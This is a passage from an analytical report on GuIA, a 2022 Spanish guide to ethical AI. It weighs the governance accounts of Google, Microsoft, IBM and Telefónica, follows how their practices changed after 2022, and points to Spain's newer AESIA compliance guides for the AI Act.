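OdiseIA and PwC name the metrics and algorithms and link to the software, but IBM gives no figure for how large a gap is acceptable. The bank still has to decide that with its lawyers and lending experts.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

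The three accounts are good evidence that these methods existed in 2022 and that the companies were willing to recommend them. But two of the companies were sponsors and the guide contains no independent tests, so the accounts are weak evidence that the methods made products fairer or safer. Belloto's "first link in the chain" argument explains why these companies' methods matter, but it isn't evidence that they work well.

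Some of the supporting evidence comes from other fields or is only a forecast. Microsoft defends checklists by citing their success in aviation, medicine and structural engineering, where the tasks and possible failures are much better understood than in AI. To support security tools, it quotes a prediction by the research firm Gartner that organisations with dedicated AI risk controls would avoid bad outcomes twice as often by 2024.

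The companies' own research contains better reasons for caution. Microsoft interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 about building fairer systems, and found needs that the academic literature had not addressed. The Google material includes a 2018 study of saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model. When the researchers scrambled the model's weights, its predictions became unreliable, but some of the maps looked the same as before. An explanation can therefore look convincing even when it has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

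IBM provides only two metrics for the quality of explanations and says that no objective measure is possible because so much depends on who receives the explanation. Yet it also says that companies unable to explain their AI's decisions should not operate in the market. Without an agreed test of a good explanation, it would be hard to hold any company, including IBM, to that standard.

Condensing so much technical material also introduced mistakes. For example, Google's general advice is that an alarm should detect as many real dangers as possible, even at the risk of false alarms. Fourteen pages later, GuIA gives the same reason for a fire detector to have low sensitivity, which would make it miss more real fires. Anyone who wants to use a particular method should go to its original documentation.

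### What the companies have changed since 2022

The biggest change is to Google's list of AI it would not pursue. OdiseIA reproduces the list's four categories: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. The digital rights group EFF lists the same four among the points Google has since removed. Google announced the change on 4 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It had written the original principles in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Department of Defense.

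In the new version, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). These procedures do not rule out any particular use. Google had warned in 2022 that its list might evolve, so it did not break a binding commitment. But the change clearly illustrates OdiseIA's distinction between ethics and law, because the company made the rule and could remove it. The AI Act does not replace that rule for weapons, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

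Microsoft still has the same principles, but according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), it re-engineered its Responsible AI Standard, the internal requirements for its AI systems, during the past year. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* that the revised standard reflects the different roles Microsoft plays when it develops or deploys models, platform services and applications. The guide's process differs because it starts from one project with one intended use, while a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products that its developer never sees.

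The web version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central pre-release check that teams have dealt with the risks properly. Microsoft now organises this work around the four functions of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that wants to copy Microsoft's governance should start from the current documents and use the 2022 account as background.

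In 2023 IBM launched watsonx.governance, which incorporated OpenScale's monitoring and extended it to models that generate text, images or code. Tools in the guide may no longer have active maintainers, which is worth checking before building a process around one.

Generative models are the largest gap in the practical material. The companies discuss chatbots and earlier language models such as Google's BERT, but most of their fairness tools are designed for models that classify people or predict a number. A false-negative rate makes sense for loan decisions, which can be compared with a right answer, but not for a model that drafts reference letters, where bias may lie in the tone or in what the letter leaves out. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, need further checks on which tools they can use, what they may do without permission and how someone can stop them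 during a task. Impact assessments and reviews of sensitive uses are still useful for these systems, but a company would have to design most of the tests itself.

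## Telefónica's case and the guide's use since 2022

Telefónica's case is the guide's only full account of a company that mainly applies AI in its own business instead of supplying tools to others. It takes up ten pages and covers who in the company has to think about ethics, when, and whom they ask if they are unsure. The company had worked with big data since 2011 and appointed a chief data officer in 2016. By 2022, AI was part of products such as Aura, its virtual assistant.

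Telefónica published five AI principles in 2018. Its AI should be fair, be transparent and explainable, put people first, and have privacy and security designed in, and its suppliers and partners should meet the same standards. *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (2020) describes "Responsible AI by Design", the company's method for applying them. The method has five parts, including the principles, staff training, a questionnaire and a governance model. OdiseIA's "ethics by design" combines these four with technical tools. The guide's general method therefore looks very much like the one Telefónica already had, so Telefónica's case does not independently confirm that the method works.

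### From a principle to a product decision

As OdiseIA describes it, a product passes through up to five steps:

1. **Training.** Employees learn the basics of AI, the five principles, the governance model and some practical examples. The course is open to people in any role.
2. **Questionnaire.** The product manager and the development team complete an online questionnaire during design, and return to it at later stages of the life cycle. It gives recommendations that depend on their answers.
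3. **Responsible AI Champion.** This person answers the team's questions, suggests measures and can consult a community of experts.
4. **Core team.** If the champion cannot settle a doubt, it goes to a central group that coordinates all the champions and works with the data, privacy and social responsibility offices.
5. **Responsible Business Office.** In exceptional cases, where the core team and its wider network of experts find no solution, this office decides.

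Suppose a team wants to predict which customers are about to leave so that it can offer them a discount. The questionnaire covers sensitive variables, such as gender and nationality, and correlations between variables. The team finds that postcode closely tracks nationality in its data, but that the model performs worse without postcode. The team takes the problem to its champion, who may know of a similar case. If the champion doesn't, the core team looks at the problem.

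Every business unit that uses AI or big data, or plans to, needs at least one champion. The role isn't full-time, and the people who take it on range from data scientists to privacy managers. They work close to the developers, so they should understand the product well, but this may also make it harder for them to tell a colleague that a launch has to wait.

Telefónica made the ethical evaluation a phase of its existing product development process. This is probably the case's most useful idea for other companies, because a separate ethics procedure is easy to forget when a deadline is close.

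OdiseIA mentions tools several times in the Telefónica case but does not name any software that the company used to measure bias or explain a model. It also does not say whether Telefónica had tried any of the Google, Microsoft or IBM tools described in the preceding chapters. In the statement that closes the case, two Telefónica executives, Elena Valderrábano and Francisco Montalvo, write that they are still working on the technical layer that builds ethical principles into products.

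### A questionnaire that relies on doubt

Telefónica built its method around a questionnaire that gives recommendations and leaves the decision to people. The method therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Google's advice against ethics checklists.

Google Cloud and Telefónica differ more in what starts a review. Google Cloud had committees that examined products and custom deals, while at Telefónica a case moves up only when somebody has a doubt they can't resolve. OdiseIA presents this as replacing approval from the top with individual responsibility, and says the system assumes everyone wants to implement AI ethically.

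That makes the method less work to run in a large company, but a product manager may overlook a problem or, when in a hurry, avoid raising a doubt. The 2020 paper mentions a possible safeguard that OdiseIA leaves out, which is that Telefónica logs all the questionnaires. An auditor could check the answers in a sample of those that raised no concerns. A company that copies the method should keep such a log and audit it.

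### What Telefónica's results show

The only result given in the case is that more than 3,500 employees had taken the training. OdiseIA does not report how many questionnaires teams completed, how many cases reached the core team, or whether Telefónica ever changed or dropped a product as a result. It still describes including governance in product development as a successful method that Telefónica has proved over several years. It also lists expected benefits, such as lower compliance risk and greater appeal to investors, but gives no figures for them.

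Like the technology companies' accounts, Telefónica's shows that a procedure exists, and it is some evidence that a large organisation can run it, but it does not show that the procedure prevents harm. Two of the people involved are also named contributors to the guide: Montalvo, then Telefónica's chief data officer, and Richard Benjamins of OdiseIA. The *Responsible AI Expert Series* (2025) from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, gives Benjamins's post at Telefónica as Chief AI & Data Strategist, but his exact dates in that post are unclear. These ties do not make the description false, but they mean that nobody independent vouched for the word "success".

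### How Telefónica's practice has changed

In a position paper, Telefónica (2023) described the 2018 principles as binding within the company. It then replaced them with the six in *Telefonica Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2024), dated 26 June. The company attributes the revision to its own experience, generative AI and the AI Act. The table compares some of the commitments.

| Subject | 2018 principles, as the guide presents them | 2024 principles |
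|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Telefónica will make sure it understands the logic behind its systems' decisions | It tries to understand the logic, and balances explainability against performance |
| Suppliers | It commits to checking the logic and data that suppliers use | It strives to ensure that systems work correctly, including those with third-party components |
| Human oversight | No explicit commitment | Crucial, in a form that suits each use |
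| Environment | Part of a separate set of design principles | A principle of its own, covering energy efficiency and carbon footprint |

The new text covers more subjects but commits Telefónica to less on two of the old ones. It is probably more honest for the company to say "try" and "strive" now that it uses large models made by others, whose workings even their developers can't fully explain. These commitments are also harder to break, because if Telefónica could not explain a decision, it would have broken the 2018 commitment but could still say it had met the 2024 one.

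The governance model has changed too. Telefónica approved a company-wide version in 2023, and its current description lists four main tasks: identify the AI solutions in use, assess their risks, choose measures to reduce those risks, and verify that systems meet the requirements before release. If Telefónica verifies every system, this partly fixes the questionnaire's weakness, because the check no longer depends on somebody having a doubt. The accompanying four-level chart shows data protection roles, not a new version of the escalation route.

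Telefónica still has its champions. According to the company's *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles*, a group of experts now supervises compliance with the principles and advises on ethical dilemmas. Telefónica also has a Responsible AI Office, though it is unclear whether this office has taken over final decisions from the Responsible Business Office. Training has become more specialised. Telefónica describes general courses for all employees, sessions for business areas and a separate programme for champions. It also describes two internal guides, one to using generative AI and the other to developing AI products.

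Evidence of results is still scarce. In its summary of sustainability indicators for 2025, Telefónica reports 17,219 supplier audits, no material data breaches and 73,957 employees trained in its general business principles. For responsible AI, the same summary lists the office, the champions, the expert group and a new category of courses, but gives no numbers. Since Telefónica counts its supplier audits, it could presumably also count the AI systems it has reviewed and those it has stopped.

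### The ten sector editions

Telefónica's experience was of limited use to other companies, and OdiseIA knew that a hospital and an advertising agency would need different advice. For GuIA's second phase, it therefore planned to work with more than 50 companies to adapt the guide to 10 sectors. It aimed to finish within 18 months of February 2022, or by around August 2023.

OdiseIA first chose insurance because it is regulated, health for its social benefits, and advertising because people are sensitive about how companies use their data. It planned to announce the other seven sectors in March 2022. Nine companies had already confirmed that they would take part: Mapfre, Generali, Mutualidad de la Abogacía, Verti, Bdeo, t2ó, Inspide, Quirón Salud and Savia.

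Each sector would have a working group of about five companies. OdiseIA would propose uses of AI, the companies would add their experience and needs, and together they would choose cases with business value. They would then work out which principles, laws, tools and governance each case required. An insurer could have looked up a use such as assessing claims from photographs instead of working through 230 pages of general guidance. This would have filled the largest gap in the 2022 guide, which offers little help with choices that depend on the sector, such as how much error is tolerable.

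OdiseIA had also begun work within INDESIA, a consortium for AI in Spanish industry whose leading members included Repsol, Airbus and Ferrovial. It led the consortium's ethical AI group jointly with Telefónica and Microsoft.

No published sector edition has been found, for these three sectors or any other. This is weak evidence that none exists, because OdiseIA may have released material on its website or LinkedIn channel. But a series of ten guides made with more than 50 companies should be easier to find, so the phase probably did not produce everything OdiseIA had planned.

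One of the nine companies, Mutualidad de la Abogacía (now Mutualidad), did publish a report on AI ethics in March 2023 (Mutualidad, 2023). It covers the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, the OECD and UNESCO texts, and good practices in organisations, and includes interviews with experts. It also covers principles for ethical AI from UNESPA, the Spanish insurers' association, so insurers already had guidance for their sector. The report has no evident link to GuIA and can't be counted as its insurance edition.

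### The courses and the community

OdiseIA said in 2022 that it had reached agreements with business schools and universities to train executives and students. It did not name the institutions or say how many people they would teach. It invited others to get in touch if they wanted to add the material to their courses. No results of this plan have been published.

The community did get its LinkedIn channel, but no second edition of the general guide incorporating readers' comments appears to have been published. Without one, the community could discuss the text but not correct it, and the mistakes in the legal and technical chapters remain in the document on PwC's website.

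### The guide's reception

Most public information about GuIA comes from the organisations that made it. The press coverage that is easy to find, such as the article in Panorama Audiovisual, is about the launch in November 2020 and relays the speakers' hopes. It contains no assessment of the guide's quality because the text was published 15 months later.

SEDIA's support is no better as a guide to quality, because supporting a project is different from examining the finished product and approving it.

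Telefónica's principles, questionnaire and champions came before GuIA, which borrowed from them, so Telefónica is not an example of a company that adopted the guide. When it revised its principles in 2024, Telefónica wrote that they were in line with those of the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, and did not mention GuIA. The omission doesn't prove that the guide had no influence there, but Telefónica is the guide's best-known example of a company practising ethical AI, and a reference would have been easier to get from it than from any other company.

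It is unclear how many other organisations have used the guide, how often academic work and later Spanish guides cite it, and what independent critics think of it. A company naming a decision it made differently because of GuIA, or a comparison between teams that used it and teams that did not, would be better evidence of the guide's effect than the number of people who opened the document.

### What Spanish organisations can use now

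Companies with high-risk systems now have more specific help. On 11 December 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced 16 guides to complying with the AI Act. SEDIA, which had supported GuIA, published them with AESIA (Spain's AI supervisory agency) and other authorities.

AESIA's guides grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under the authorities' supervision. This gives them an advantage over GuIA, whose practical advice came mainly from suppliers describing their own products. According to AESIA, the European Commission's working group will also use the Spanish guides as a basis for the European ones.

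The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which has compiled the guides in English, outlines their contents. Guides 3 to 15 cover particular requirements, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, cybersecurity, technical documentation and incident reporting. Guide 16 explains how to use a set of checklists to assess compliance, find gaps and plan how to close them. Checklists suit legal compliance better than ethics because the law lists what a provider must do.

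The guides are not legally binding. In the first, AESIA explains that they neither replace nor develop the legislation, but offer recommendations until harmonised European standards are ready. A company that follows them could still breach the AI Act. They also predate the 2026 amendment that postponed most high-risk duties. AESIA (2025) promised to update them once the EU had approved that amendment, so readers should check each guide's date before relying on its deadlines.

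Other Spanish guides are for particular readers. IBM and Esade's *Guía de Consejeros para una IA ética* (2025) is for company directors, who have to supervise AI without building it. Esade, a business school, summarises the guide's three principles: AI should increase human intelligence and never replace it, systems should be transparent and explainable, and companies should acknowledge who created the ideas and data they use. The last principle reflects the disputes over generative AI and has no direct equivalent among GuIA's eight principles. The guide also considers how boards might use AI, for example to prepare documents or simulate scenarios, without giving up their own judgement. ISMS Forum, a Spanish information security association, has a more operational guide to AI governance, which includes maps of strategic and operational risks and covers the NIST risk framework and compliance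 with the AI Act.

A company that has to comply with the high-risk rules should start with the AESIA guides rather than GuIA. GuIA is more useful for the many systems that fall outside those rules. An online shop that recommends products has few duties under the AI Act, but its system can still treat some customers worse than others or use more energy than it needs. GuIA gives the shop's staff principles to discuss, fairness measures to try and an example, Telefónica's champions, of how to decide who should deal with doubts.
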